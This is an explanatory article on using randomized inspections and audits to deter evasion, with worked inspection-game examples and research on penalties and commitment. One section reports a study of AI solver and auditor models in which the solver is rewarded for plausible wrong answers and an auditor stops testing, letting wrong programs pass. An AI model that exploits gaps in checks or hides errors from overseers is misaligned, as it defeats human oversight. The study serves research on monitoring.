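# Deliberate randomization and perturbation in oversight

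## What lock-in means and where an overseer can use chance

Oversight means checking, testing or rewarding others so that they keep to a rule or serve some purpose. Customs inspectors, tax authorities, safety regulators, employers and companies that train AI systems all do it. The party being overseen is the agent, which may be a person, a firm or a machine. An overseer can rarely look at everything, so it has to choose, and it can use a random number to decide which tax return to audit, which morning to inspect a care home, or which questions to put in a test. Deliberate randomization means leaving such choices to chance, usually because anyone who can predict the overseer can work around it. In a related practice, perturbation, the overseer deliberately changes the agent's conditions, rewards or actions to test the agent or change its behavior.

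The mathematics grew out of arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, worked out how an inspector with a fixed number of inspections should spread them over a series of events, such as seismic events that might each be a secret nuclear test. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) traces the field from those test-ban studies through the Non-Proliferation Treaty to later agreements on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons. Researchers have since applied the same models, known as inspection games, to tax auditing, fare evasion, pollution and homeland security (von Stengel, 2014, *Recursive Inspection Games*).

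### One shipment a day

In a simple example, an agent sends one shipment a day, five a week, and the overseer can open one of the five. Honest handling counts as zero for the agent. Cheating, such as sending short weight, gains the agent 10 if the shipment stays closed and loses it 40 if the overseer opens it. The overseer loses 4 in staff time for each check, whatever the result, and 20 for each violation it misses. The exact numbers are arbitrary, as long as the agent gains from cheating only when the shipment stays closed and the overseer gains from checking only when the agent has cheated.

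| | Agent is honest | Agent cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer checks | overseer −4, agent 0 | overseer −4, agent −40 |
| Overseer does not check | overseer 0, agent 0 | overseer −20, agent 10 |

This section uses terms from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The numbers in the table are payoffs. A strategy is a plan that covers every situation the player might meet, such as "cheat on any day but Monday", while cheating on one particular Tuesday is a move. A best response is the strategy with the highest payoff for a player, given what the other side is doing. If the overseer is certain to check, the agent's best response is to be honest, since 0 beats −40. If the overseer is certain not to check, the agent's best response is to cheat, since 10 beats 0.

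An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so nobody gains by changing alone. Two drivers who both keep to the left are in equilibrium. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody. Two clerks who both take bribes are also in equilibrium if each would suffer for being the only honest one.

Strategies can also include dice. A mixed strategy chooses among actions with fixed probabilities, for instance "open today's shipment with probability one in ten". Against such a plan the agent has to think in averages. The audit probability is the chance that the overseer checks a given shipment, and the expected penalty is that chance multiplied by the cost of getting caught. At one in ten it is 0.1 × 40 = 4. The expected gain is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so cheating brings in 5 a shipment on average, and an agent that looks only at the average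 will cheat. At one in two the expected penalty is 20 and the expected gain 5, and the same agent will behave. For any audit probability *p*, cheating is worth

10(1 − *p*) − 40*p* = 10 − 50*p*

and the value of *p* at which violating stops paying is the deterrence threshold, here 0.2.

Now suppose the overseer opens the shipment every Monday. The overseer then checks 20% of all shipments, which equals the threshold, but the audit probability is 100% on Monday and zero from Tuesday to Friday. Once the agent has noticed, its best response is to send an honest box on Monday and cheat on the other four days, for a gain of 40 a week. The overseer loses 84 a week, 4 for the check and 80 for the four violations.

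The overseer can't easily tell that the agent cheats on the four unchecked days. Every box the overseer has opened was in order, and the Monday check is worth making, since the weekly loss would be 100 without it. Moving the check to Wednesday, or to any other fixed day, helps only until the agent learns the new day. It then cheats on the other four, and the loss returns to 84.

### Three ways to get stuck

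Lock-in is behaviour that harms the overseer's purpose and that no party, acting or learning alone, has reason to leave. Both halves of the definition matter. A settled habit of honest shipping is just as stable as a settled habit of cheating, but it harms nothing and so is no lock-in. And a violation that the agent would give up tomorrow of its own accord is a nuisance of another kind. (Economists also use "lock-in" for technological path dependence, where people stay with an early standard such as a keyboard layout because switching is costly; that usage concerns the persistence of a technology and needs no overseer at all.)

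The Monday check illustrates the simplest form of lock-in, the predictable gap, where the agent exploits a gap in the checking and has no reason to stop. This is not an equilibrium in the strict sense. If the overseer could move its check from Monday to Tuesday without the agent knowing, it would catch a violation and cut that week's loss from 84 to 64. The lock-in holds because the overseer keeps to a schedule that the agent knows, whether out of habit, because of a staff rota or because the law requires notice. The predictable gap is therefore also the easiest form to undo, since the overseer can do it alone by giving up the fixed schedule.

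A harder case is a group of agents stuck in the worse of several equilibria. Suppose the example now has ten agents, each sending a shipment a day. The overseer always finds out by evening who cheated, but it has the staff to pursue only one cheat a day, whom it picks at random. If *k* agents cheat, each has a 1/*k* chance of paying the 40, so cheating is worth 10 − 50/*k* on average. When all ten cheat, each gains 5 on average, which an agent would give up by turning honest. When only one cheats, it is sure to pay 40. Universal cheating and universal honesty are therefore both equilibria with the same agents, staff and fines, and the group's history determines which one it is in. If one agent turned honest, the other nine would still gain by cheating, but if six did so at once, the remaining four would lose an average of 2.5 a shipment and have reason to turn honest too.

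This is different from a trap with only one equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes soldiers before a battle. A soldier who expects defeat wants to escape, and a soldier who expects victory thinks it will come without his help. Each therefore has a reason to run whichever outcome he expects, and the army can dissolve before the enemy fires. On this reasoning, there is no better equilibrium to nudge the army towards, so a commander has to change the payoffs, for example by punishing deserters.

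A learner can also get stuck when no other party's behavior keeps it there. Suppose the agent is a dispatch program that keeps a running average of what each way of handling a shipment has earned and always picks the higher one. It tried honest handling once, on a day when a truck broke down, and recorded −5. Cheating has averaged 10. Later, a customer starts paying a bonus of 15 for goods that arrive in full. The program never collects the bonus because it never sends another full box, so its average for honesty stays at −5. This is not an equilibrium in the game theorist's sense, since the program would gain 5 a shipment by switching. But its own estimates still favor cheating, and only honest handling could correct them. That is why the definition covers parties learning alone as well as acting alone.

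### Contrived randomness

In public administration, control by unpredictability is called contrived randomness. The term comes from Christopher Hood, a British scholar of government. Hood (1995), in *Control Over Bureaucracy*, lists it with three other basic ways of controlling officials: competition, mutuality (colleagues watching one another) and review (someone with authority checking the work). These four types draw on the anthropologist Mary Douglas's classification of ways of life, and contrived randomness corresponds to fatalism, the outlook of people who do not expect to control what happens to them. The two are connected because an official who cannot predict when the inspector will come, or who will be working at the next desk, has little to gain from plotting anything that depends on either.

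Scott's *Regulating the Public Sector* recounts Hood's examples, which include snap inspections of schools and prisons and the random reassignment of tax officials. A snap inspection closes a predictable gap, as an unannounced Thursday check would in the shipment case. Reassignment arguably does more. A standing arrangement between a tax official and a taxpayer is itself a small bad equilibrium, because both profit and neither wants to be the one to end it. The arrangement also depends on both expecting to meet again, which they can't count on if a random draw may send the official to another district next month.

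Scott adds that Hood thought governments used the method too little. According to Bevan and Hood (2004), in *Targets, inspections, and transparency*, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham recommended combining randomness with inspection nearly two centuries earlier. *Analysis on the stochastic evolution process of low-carbon transformation for supplier groups* describes a present-day version in China, called "double random and one public", in which the government picks both the inspectors and the firms at random and then publishes the results. The paper, a mathematical model of construction suppliers, assumes that firms find the blind spots in regular, announced inspections and that surprise visits work better, but measures neither.

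### Where chance can enter

An overseer has four main places to put a random draw, and they do not all work against the same kind of lock-in.

| What the overseer leaves to chance | In the shipment example | What it works against |
|---|---|---|
| Which acts it checks, and when | A draw decides which day's box the overseer opens | A predictable gap in coverage |
| What a test contains | A draw decides whether the inspector weighs the goods, examines them or reads the paperwork | A predictable gap in what the overseer looks at |
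| How it sets rewards | A draw at the end of the week decides whether the bonus depends on speed or on condition | A predictable gap in what the overseer measures |
| Which actions the agent must try | On a few days chosen by lot, the agent has to handle the box honestly whatever it thinks best | A learner that has stopped trying alternatives; sometimes a group in the worse equilibrium |

When checks, tests and rewards are fixed, the agent can find out what they don't cover and put its effort, or its cheating, there. Bevan and Hood made this argument about the National Health Service in England, where the government gave hospitals and other bodies star ratings based on targets. For the first two years, managers knew the government's priorities but not exactly how it would turn them into a rating. They then asked for the full specification before each year began. Bevan and Hood compared this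 to demanding that every speed camera carry a notice saying when it is on and what speed sets it off.

Bevan and Hood's remedy for the content of assessment was the unseen examination, since a student who cannot tell which questions will come up is safest revising the whole syllabus. They illustrated the problem with rewards through the story of a Soviet nail factory that made only enormous nails because its target was in tonnes. If the manager had not known whether the planners would count tonnes or nails, making only enormous nails would have been a gamble. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but Bevan and Hood call the nail story apocryphal, and they report no trial that randomized the weights of real targets and observed what managers did.

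Randomizing rewards can also encourage the wrong behavior, whereas a random check enforces the rule the overseer cares about whichever box is opened. *Building less-flawed metrics* points out that random weights reduce the gain from exploitation, but also tie the incentive less closely to the real goal and may seem unfair to people. Suppose the overseer cares a great deal about the condition of the goods and hardly at all about speed. Tossing a coin to decide which of the two to reward will stop the agent from neglecting condition altogether, but it will also make the agent hurry unnecessarily.

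Forced exploration, which makes an agent try actions it does not currently think best, addresses a different problem. Unpredictable checks would do little to change the dispatch program's behavior while it holds its stale estimate of −5 for honest shipping, unless fines pushed its average for cheating below −5. A few compulsory honest shipments would show it the bonus directly. In the group of ten, forcing one agent at a time to be honest on scattered days would produce no lasting change. The random draw would have to select at least six agents at once.

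More chance is not always better. Hood expected each of his four types of control to produce worse side-effects the more a government relied on it, and thought that combining two of them was also likely to be unstable. Bevan and Hood wanted randomness only as part of a broader mix. An inspection date known in advance makes an organisation examine itself carefully before the inspectors arrive, and wholly random timing would remove that benefit. Bevan and Hood worried even more about unpredictability in what is assessed, because a manager who cannot tell what will count may stop planning altogether and treat the rating as a lottery.

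## Why checks should be unpredictable: the inspection game

The overseer in the shipment example loses 84 a week by opening the box every Monday. To find a better plan, we can ask which combinations of checking and cheating are stable. The agent is honest if a check is certain and cheats if none is coming. The overseer would rather skip the check when the agent is honest, but would rather spend 4 on a check than lose 20 when the agent cheats. No pair of pure strategies (plans without randomness) is stable, because in each of the four outcomes one side would gain by switching.

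A pair of mixed strategies can be stable if each side's probabilities leave the other indifferent between its two actions. The agent is indifferent when the audit probability *p* equals the deterrence threshold, 10/(10 + 40) = 0.2.

For the overseer, a check costs 4, and skipping it costs 20 times the probability *q* that the agent cheats. The two are equal when

*q* = 4 / 20 = 0.2

The results match only because of the numbers in the example. In general, if the agent gains *g* from an unseen violation and loses *F* from a caught one, and the overseer loses *c* by checking and *d* by missing a violation, then *p* = *g*/(*g* + *F*) and *q* = *c*/*d*.

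In this equilibrium the overseer still opens one box in five on average, as it did on the Monday schedule, but decides at random each morning whether to inspect. Without hiring anyone or raising the fine, it cuts its loss to 4 a shipment, or 20 a week instead of 84, and the agent's weekly profit falls from 40 to nothing. But the agent still cheats on one shipment in five. If there are many agents, a fifth of them cheat and the rest are honest.

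Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, applied the same reasoning to ticket checks on public transport in Munich. A passenger who dodges the fare saves its price if no inspector comes and pays the fine otherwise, so the equilibrium share of passengers to check is the fare divided by the fine. Munich checked close to that share. But in equilibrium the fines should also just cover the cost of the inspectors, and in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus speculates, without having measured it, that the checks were not purely random, since habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors in time, and that the inspectors took too little account of how travel varies by hour. If so, the city was paying for the right number of checks but losing part of their value because some passengers could anticipate them.

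### The paradox of penalties

Suppose the agent now loses 80 instead of 40 when the overseer catches it. In equilibrium, the audit probability falls to 10/90, or one in nine, and the agent cheats exactly as often as before, contrary to common sense. The penalty does not appear in the formula for *q*, because *q* has to make the overseer indifferent, and the overseer's costs have not changed. The overseer is no better off, because it saves about 0.36 a shipment on checks but loses the same amount through the extra violations it misses.

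The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument about criminals and the police in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990). He objected that earlier theories treated the criminal as calculating against fixed odds, when the police also respond to what criminals do. Harsher sentences then lead to less policing, and the crime rate doesn't change. Lowering it would require changing the payoffs of the police. In the shipment game, halving the cost of a check to 2 halves the violation rate to 0.1 and leaves the audit probability unchanged. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this pattern, in which each side's payoffs determine the other side's behavior, the "strategic incentive effect".

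The result is mathematically correct, but it describes real police forces or inspectorates only if its premises hold, and critics have disputed those premises one by one.

The first is that both sides choose at the same time. *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1992) showed that the result fails when the policy-maker moves first. If an overseer could commit to an audit probability of 0.21, cheating would lose money on average, so the agent would be honest and the overseer would pay only for the checks, at 0.84 a shipment. With the penalty at 80, a probability of 0.12 would be enough, and the checks would cost 0.48 a shipment. Heavier penalties therefore help such an overseer by making honesty cheaper to enforce. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a handbook survey, describes this kind of leadership as a natural fit for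 inspection, where the inspector can announce its plan in advance. Counterintuitive results can still occur when the inspector moves first. In the variant studied in *Rewarding policemen increases crime* (Andreozzi, 2004), stronger incentives to enforce the law produce more violations, the opposite of their effect in the simultaneous game.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also found that the simultaneous version holds only when the players choose among separate options and the changes in payoffs are small enough. A large change can alter the kind of game being played. If the penalty were so light that an agent gained from cheating even when caught, it would cheat on every shipment. Raising the penalty past that point would cut violations from 100% to 20%, but further increases would have no effect. In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) replied to critics with two more models, one in which both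 sides lack information about each other and one with more than two strategies, and reached the original conclusion in both. Researchers have continued to argue over which payoffs are realistic. In *Does Punishment Matter?*, Pradiptyo (2007) rebuilt the game from mostly British findings about criminal justice and concluded that severity may affect offending after all, though less reliably than incentives for people who obey the law.

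### What the inspector wants

The paradox also depends on an inspector who checks less as soon as violations become rare. Many real inspectors can't make that choice. Suppose a fixed staff must open exactly 15% of boxes, whatever it finds. At a penalty of 40, cheating gains an agent 2.5 per shipment on average, so every agent cheats. At 80, it loses 3.5, so none does. Raising the penalty deters cheating here, as common sense expects, because nobody cuts the checks in response.

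The violation rate also depends on who receives the fine. In Munich the transport association did, and in Avenhaus's solution the share of passengers who dodge the fare is the cost of a check divided by the fine. Doubling the fine would halve both fare dodging and checking. If the overseer in the shipment game kept the fine of 40, a violation rate of 4/60, about 7%, would make it indifferent between checking and not checking, compared with 20% when the money goes elsewhere. If the overseer instead paid a bonus of 5 to any agent whose box it opened and found in order, checking would cost more, especially when most agents are honest, and the equilibrium violation rate would rise from 20% to 36%.

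People don't behave quite as this theory predicts. In experimental inspection games where employers could fine or reward workers only after an inspection, fines and rewards reduced shirking about equally well. When employers could also fine or reward without inspecting, rewards worked better than fines. These employers could choose whether to give a reward, so it could be a response to good work as well as an added cost of inspecting. The calculation above leaves out that response.

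Another premise is that the two sides meet only once. An overseer who thinks only about today's shipment will skip the check whenever fewer than one agent in five is cheating. But if agents learn from experience, skipping checks now leads to more violations later, so an overseer who expects to stay has reason to keep checking. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, solved a model in which one lasting inspector faces a population of potential offenders who consider only the short run and calculate imperfectly. The forward-looking inspector does as well as one who can commit to an audit probability. In the shipment example, the cost would fall from 4 towards 0.8 without any formal promise. This weakens the paradox for established authorities, though a manager due to leave in six months may not look that far ahead.

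### Theft in the laboratory

The last premise is that both sides calculate exactly. Each is supposed to choose odds that leave the other indifferent, which is not how people ordinarily weigh a risk. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested this premise with 196 people, and Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, gave a fuller account of the same experiments at the University of Leipzig.

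Participants first earned money in a quiz. The computer then made half of them inspectors for all 30 rounds and let the other half steal from one another. A theft brought the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspector could pay 5 to look at one person's decision and received 10 for discovering a theft. The penalty was 6 points in one half of the session and 25 in the other, and the researchers ran the two halves in both orders. With these numbers the equilibrium theft rate is 5/10, or 50%, at either penalty. The inspection rate should be 5/6, or 83%, under the low penalty and 5/25, or 20%, under the high one. (A caught thief keeps the loot in this version, so the formula is the gain over the penalty.)

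| Condition | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty, played first | 83% | 48–56% | 50% | 54–66% |
| High penalty, played second | 20% | 31–40% | 50% | 33–46% |
| High penalty, played first | 20% | 42–56% | 50% | 44–52% |
| Low penalty, played second | 83% | 54–64% | 50% | 64–72% |

The observed ranges cover the middle half of the round-by-round averages. Inspectors inspected less when the penalty was high, but the drop was far smaller than Tsebelis's argument requires, and theft fell too. In *Crime and Punishment* (2006), an early analysis of the data, Rauhut estimated that the high penalty reduced theft by 21 percentage points and inspection by 15.

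The thieves responded sensibly to the inspectors' actual behavior. At an inspection rate of about 52% and a penalty of 6, a theft earned almost 2 points on average. At 36% and a penalty of 25, it lost 4. Someone maximizing their expected points would have stolen every time in the first case and never in the second. Participants did steal less in the second case, but they didn't go to either extreme. Penalties deterred theft because the inspectors didn't reduce inspections as much as they would have in equilibrium.

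Rauhut and Junker put this down to limited rationality and simulated it. Their artificial players reproduced the human pattern best when about half of each decision was random noise. That is suggestive, but the noise itself pulls both rates towards 50%, roughly where the human rates were. They also acknowledge that the result depends on the kind of noise. Fifteen rounds per penalty may also have been too few, since Rauhut's analysis found that people learn slowly in this game. The experiment does count against the confident prediction that a tougher penalty will have no effect on violations.

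### Rare checks, large fines

Tsebelis was arguing against a tradition that the economist Gary Becker began in 1968. Becker treated crime as a rational choice under risk. In Rauhut and Junker's notation, an offender who gains *g* and faces a punishment *p* with probability *c* expects a payoff of *g* − *cp*, so deterrence depends only on the product *cp*. Checks take staff time, while a fine just moves money from one party to another, so an authority can halve the checks, double the fine and get the same deterrence at lower cost. Taken to its extreme, this reasoning implies very rare checks and the largest fine available.

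In the shipment game, a penalty of 990 puts the deterrence threshold at 10/1,000, so an overseer that can commit to its audit probability needs to open only slightly more than one box in a hundred. Random selection is essential at such low rates, because a scheduled check on one box in a hundred would not deter cheating on the other ninety-nine, however large the fine.

Several problems keep the argument from being taken anywhere near its extreme. Inspectors make mistakes, so a ruinous fine will sometimes fall on an honest agent. If small and large violations both carry the maximum penalty, an agent that has already committed a small one has little reason not to commit a large one. The authority may also have less control over detection than Becker's model assumes. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* examines an authority that must delegate monitoring, and finds that it could not implement many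 monitoring policies, particularly intensive ones, even with unlimited money for rewards. In that case, no budget can reduce crime below a certain level.

The most basic limit is that penalties are finite. A firm can lose no more than it owns, and an employee can lose a job only once. If the agent could gain 1,000 from one violation and the largest possible penalty is still 40, the threshold becomes 1,000/1,040, or about 0.96. Avenhaus reaches the same condition for arms control, where a state will keep to a treaty only if the chance of escaping detection is below 1/(1 + *d*/*b*), where *d* is the gain and *b* is the sanction. Here that is under 4%. Random sampling would save only about one check in twenty-five, so the overseer would probably do better to check everything or make the violation physically impossible.

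Even the low threshold in the original example protects only against agents that respond to it, and some may underestimate the odds of being caught or not care about the penalty. At a 20% audit rate, such an agent's first violation has an 80% chance of going undetected. If the agent keeps cheating, the chance that the overseer has caught it at least once rises to 49% after three violations and 89% after ten. That is good enough for short weight, where the damage from each box is small and the agent can repay it. But random checks do little to prevent a single irreversible act, such as releasing a pathogen or handing over a secret, by an agent they have failed to deter.

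### Do learners find the equilibrium?

The theory doesn't explain how the two sides arrive at their odds. Suppose each adjusts to what the other has been doing. When checks are rare, violations rise, so the overseer checks more. Violations then fall, and the overseer checks less. In Rauhut and Junker's simulations, players who remembered everything and made no random errors went through such cycles. Their long-run average rates of checking and violation matched the equilibrium, but the rates were usually well above or below it. An overseer might therefore mistake a temporary drop in violations for a lasting solution.

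The same difficulty arises when both parties are AI models in training. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, studied a game between a *solver*, a model that produces answers, and an *auditor*, a model that decides whether to challenge them. Training makes the behavior that earns reward more likely, and it is only in this sense that the models have incentives. The solver gets a reward *r*<sub>A</sub> unless an audit finds its answer bad, in which case it gets the lower *r*<sub>M</sub>. It also gets something extra, Ω, from a bad answer whether or not anyone catches it, since training on human ratings can favor plausible but wrong answers over admissions of ignorance. The auditor earns *r*<sub>catch</sub> for catching a bad answer, and pays *r*<sub>audit</sub> for each audit and *r*<sub>fp</sub> for challenging a good one. The mixed equilibrium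 is

probability of a good answer = (*r*<sub>catch</sub> − *r*<sub>audit</sub>) / (*r*<sub>catch</sub> + *r*<sub>fp</sub>)

probability of an audit = Ω / (*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>M</sub>)

Tsebelis's paradox appears in these formulas: a wider gap between the solver's reward and its punishment reduces auditing but leaves the share of good answers unchanged. The finite-penalty problem is also worse here, because the solver keeps Ω even when caught. If Ω exceeds the gap, the solver will produce bad answers even if every answer is audited.

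Agarwal and colleagues note that learners who start near this equilibrium do not always converge to it. At the equilibrium each side is indifferent between its options, so neither has an incentive to keep its odds fixed. If the auditor checks slightly less often than the equilibrium rate, the solver's reward favors bad answers, and more bad answers raise the reward for auditing. By the time auditing has returned to its equilibrium rate, the share of bad answers is too high, so auditing keeps rising and pushes that share back down. Two learners making very small adjustments circle the equilibrium, and with larger steps they can spiral away from it.

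The human in charge wants good answers with hardly any audits, but the equilibrium doesn't produce this, because a solver that is never audited has a strong incentive to let its answers get worse. Agarwal and colleagues therefore keep changing the rewards while the models learn. A controller picks one of eight reward tables, trains the solver and then the auditor under it, measures the results on separate problems, and picks again. It uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random score for each option around its estimated value, with a wider spread for options it has tried less, and picks the option with the highest score. This randomness helps the controller discover which rewards work. Unlike the randomness in the shipment game, it isn't meant to hide anything from the models.

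The experiment used programming problems. Copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open coding model, acted as both solver and auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor wrote one test meant to expose a bug, or declined. Agarwal and colleagues counted a wrong program as a hallucination and reported hallucinations as a share of all samples, including those where the solver declined.

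| Training method | Hallucination rate on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.619 |
| Adaptive rewards | 0.286 |
| Fixed rewards, simple right-or-wrong | 0.608 |
| Fixed rewards, default table | 0.598 |
| Solver trained alone | 0.622 |

The adaptive method roughly halved the rate, and none of the alternatives changed it much. One of the baseline failures closely matches the theory. As the solver improved under the default table, correct programs became common and the auditor's reward for testing shrank. Partway through training, the auditor skipped testing 99.7% of the time, and wrong programs went through unchallenged.

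Much of the adaptive method's gain came from declining to answer, which was often the right decision. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the trained solver to answer the held-out problems it would have declined, it failed on 86% of them, compared with 58% when forced to answer the whole set. On LiveCodeBench, a separate collection of programming-contest problems, its hallucination rate was 0.5675, compared with 0.84 with the simple fixed rewards. But the solver declined so often there that it solved fewer problems overall, and it did worse than the untrained model by the researchers' own scoring of outcomes. Each method had only one training run, so some of the difference could be luck.

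When the total amount of training was held equal, changing the rewards less often gave better results, again in single runs. The models need time to adapt to a reward table before anyone can tell whether it works.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose an unpredictable check, though they have not tested it. A judge, such as a human, reviews every answer the auditor challenges and a random share of the rest. The random share is drawn after both models have acted, and neither sees the draw. An auditor that stays silent can then no longer be sure of hiding the solver's errors, and training can penalize it for the ones the judge finds. This guarantees some chance of exposure, but deterrence also requires that the penalty be large relative to Ω and that the combined process catch wrong answers more often than it rejects right ones.

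## Committing to a random rule and proving the draw was fair

An unpredictable check deters an agent only if the agent expects the overseer to carry it out. Commitment is the overseer's ability to bind itself to an announced rule, including a random one. In the shipment example, the overseer loses 4 per shipment in the mixed equilibrium, but only 0.84 if it commits to checking each shipment with probability 0.21.

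The announced odds have to be above 0.2. At exactly 0.2 the agent is indifferent between cheating and being honest, and the overseer loses 0.8 per shipment if the agent is honest but 16.8 if it cheats. An overseer that is unsure what the agent stands to gain should leave a wider margin. If cheating brings in 12, the threshold is 12/52, or about 0.23, and at odds of 0.21 every agent would cheat. Odds of 0.3 would cost only 0.36 more per shipment than odds of 0.21 and would deter the agent whether it gains 12 or the amount first assumed.

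### Why the promise is hard to keep

Once the announcement works, every box the overseer opens is in order. The overseer could then save 4 on any morning by leaving the box shut, and the agent could not tell whether the overseer had skipped a check or the draw had not called for one. An agent that realizes this will stop believing the announcement, and the two sides will move back towards the mixed equilibrium.

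Tax authorities have the same problem. A 1986 magazine article, Caltech's *The Tax Compliance*, describes a simple rule that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could announce, under which it would audit everyone who reports less than some cutoff and nobody else. People who earn more than the cutoff would report only the cutoff amount. People who earn less would tell the truth, because they would be certain to be audited. The audits would therefore bring in no money, but the IRS would still have to carry them all out, because otherwise high earners would start reporting even less.

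Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, in *The Tax Compliance Game*, studied an authority that makes no such promise and decides whom to audit after seeing the returns. In the simplest version of their model, incomes are either high or low, and some taxpayers are honest by habit while others lie when it pays. Some lying always remains, and if more taxpayers become willing to lie, the numbers of audits and lies stay the same because each willing taxpayer lies less often. The IRS comes closest to a binding promise on wages, where employers file their own reports and a computer flags every mismatch.

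An overseer can also hand the decision to someone with different incentives. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, considered a government that can commit only to the totals of its audit policy, since the public cannot verify the details. They showed that this government can do as well as one that can commit fully if it delegates audits to a manager whose pay depends on those totals. In the shipment example, the owner might pay a foreman for opening about a fifth of the boxes, whether or not he finds anything. The foreman would then have no reason to skip a check, even if everyone seemed honest.

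Totals are poor evidence of randomness, though. Pollrich (2017) notes in *Mediated audits* that it is hard to monitor whether an overseer is following a random policy. If each shipment has a 0.21 probability of being checked, an overseer that follows the policy will still make no checks in 31% of five-shipment weeks. An agent would have strong grounds for suspicion only after four such weeks in a row, which would happen less than 1% of the time. Even when the count is correct, the agent can't tell from it how the overseer chose the boxes.

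### One inspection in three days

Many overseers can make only a fixed number of inspections. Dresher posed this problem for arms control, and von Stengel solved a general version. As a small example, suppose there are three days and one inspection, and the agent wants to commit one violation. The agent gains 1 if it violates on a day without an inspection, loses 1 if the inspector comes that day, and gets 0 if it never violates. It sees every visit, so it always knows whether the inspection is still to come.

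The solution comes from working backwards. If the inspection is still unused on day three, the inspector is certain to use it and the agent stays honest. On day two, suppose the inspector comes with probability *p*. The agent can violate at once, or wait and violate on day three if the inspector has already been:

violate now: (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*

wait: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

The two are equal at *p* = 1/3, where each is worth 1/3. On day one, violating is again worth 1 − 2*p*. Waiting is worth *p* + (1 − *p*)/3, because the agent is free if the inspector comes today and otherwise faces the day-two situation, worth 1/3. The two options are equal at *p* = 1/4, where each is worth 1/2.

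The inspector therefore comes with probability 1/4 on day one and, if the inspection is still unused, with probability 1/3 on day two and certainty on day three. Overall, the inspection has a 1/4 chance of falling on each of the first two days and a 1/2 chance of falling on the last. Giving each day an equal chance would be worse for the inspector, because the agent could wait until day three and cheat if the inspector had already come, for an average gain of 2/3 instead of 1/2.

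Von Stengel proved that the same odds are right however many violations the agent plans, as long as the penalty for each stays proportional to its reward. An inspector using these odds therefore doesn't need to know what happened on the days it didn't inspect, which it usually doesn't learn.

Even against the best possible schedule, the agent still gains 1/2 on average, because it can count. Once the inspector has spent the visit, the remaining days are free. Independent daily draws remove this advantage. If the inspector comes with probability 1/3 each day whatever happened before, it still makes one visit in three days on average, but a visit on Monday tells the agent nothing about Tuesday. A single violation is then worth only 1/3. (Deterring it altogether would take odds above 1/2, since the penalty here is no larger than the reward.)

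The difference is greater in the shipment example, where the penalty is four times the gain. Suppose the overseer has one inspection a week and spreads it as well as von Stengel's formula allows. An agent planning one violation a week still gains 4.4 on average, and an agent that cheats as often as it can until caught gains 11.1. Inspecting each day independently with probability 0.21 takes only 5% more inspections on average and makes cheating unprofitable every day. However, the workload is uneven, with no inspections in 31% of weeks and two or more in 28%, so the overseer needs staff on call. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify an overall frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number, with a public randomization device.

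Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, added commitment to this kind of game. He pointed out that an inspector can announce its odds in advance, but an agent that has promised to keep the rules can't openly threaten to break them. In the resulting game, known as inspector leadership, the odds are still 1/4 and then 1/3, and the agent's average gain is still 1/2. But the agent now stays honest until the inspector has used its inspection, and cheats only afterwards.

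This helps the inspector, because even a caught violation is a loss for the inspector. Suppose the inspector loses 1 from a missed violation and 1/2 from a caught one. By von Stengel's formulas, leadership cuts the inspector's average loss in the three-day game from 0.8 to 0.5. The agent is exactly indifferent at these odds, so a careful inspector would announce slightly higher ones. The inspector would also need a device such as a roulette wheel, with odds the agent can verify, because an inspector facing an honest agent would prefer to save its visit.

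### Odds that depend on the agent's report

An overseer who receives a tax return or an insurance claim has information before deciding whether to check, unlike in the cases so far, and can make the audit probability depend on what the agent reports. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied contracts in which only one party knows how much it has and the other can find out only through a costly audit. He first considered contracts that fix in advance which claims will certainly be audited, then showed that random audits can do better.

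Suppose a taxpayer has an income of either 100 or 20. The tax is 40 on an income of 100 and zero on an income of 20, and anyone caught lying loses everything. If the authority audits a share *a* of the reports of 20, a taxpayer who has 100 but reports 20 pays 100*a* on average, compared with 40 for telling the truth. Auditing slightly more than 40% of the low reports is enough to deter lying, and reports of 100 need no audits. Townsend found that if there were no limit to how bad the punished party's losses could feel, the probability of an audit could fall almost to zero, much as in Becker's argument for rare checks and large fines. He presumed that there was "some machine (urn)" whose odds both sides knew, which treats the commitment problem as already solved.

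*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) derives the efficient schemes for an authority that can set both payments and audit odds. People with more wealth pay more before any audit, the chance of an audit falls as declared wealth rises, and the schemes include rebates after an audit, which allow the authority to audit less. In the example, the authority could collect 10 from everyone who reports 20, and pay 30 to those it audits and finds truthful. If it audits a third of them, an honest poor taxpayer pays nothing on average. A rich taxpayer who lies pays 10 without an audit and 100 with one, an average of 40. The audit rate needed to deter lying has fallen from 40% to a third.

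Random audits combined with rewards for truthfulness are optimal in very general circumstances, including when the authority aims to redistribute income. But Border told Caltech that he did not expect such rewards to become law. He doubted that it would be fair for the government to "throw the dice" and pay some honest people but not others, or that lawmakers would reward citizens for doing what they ought to do anyway. The IRS also controls only its audits, since Congress sets taxes and fines. The scheme treats taxpayers as indifferent to risk, although most people would rather not have their income depend on a draw.

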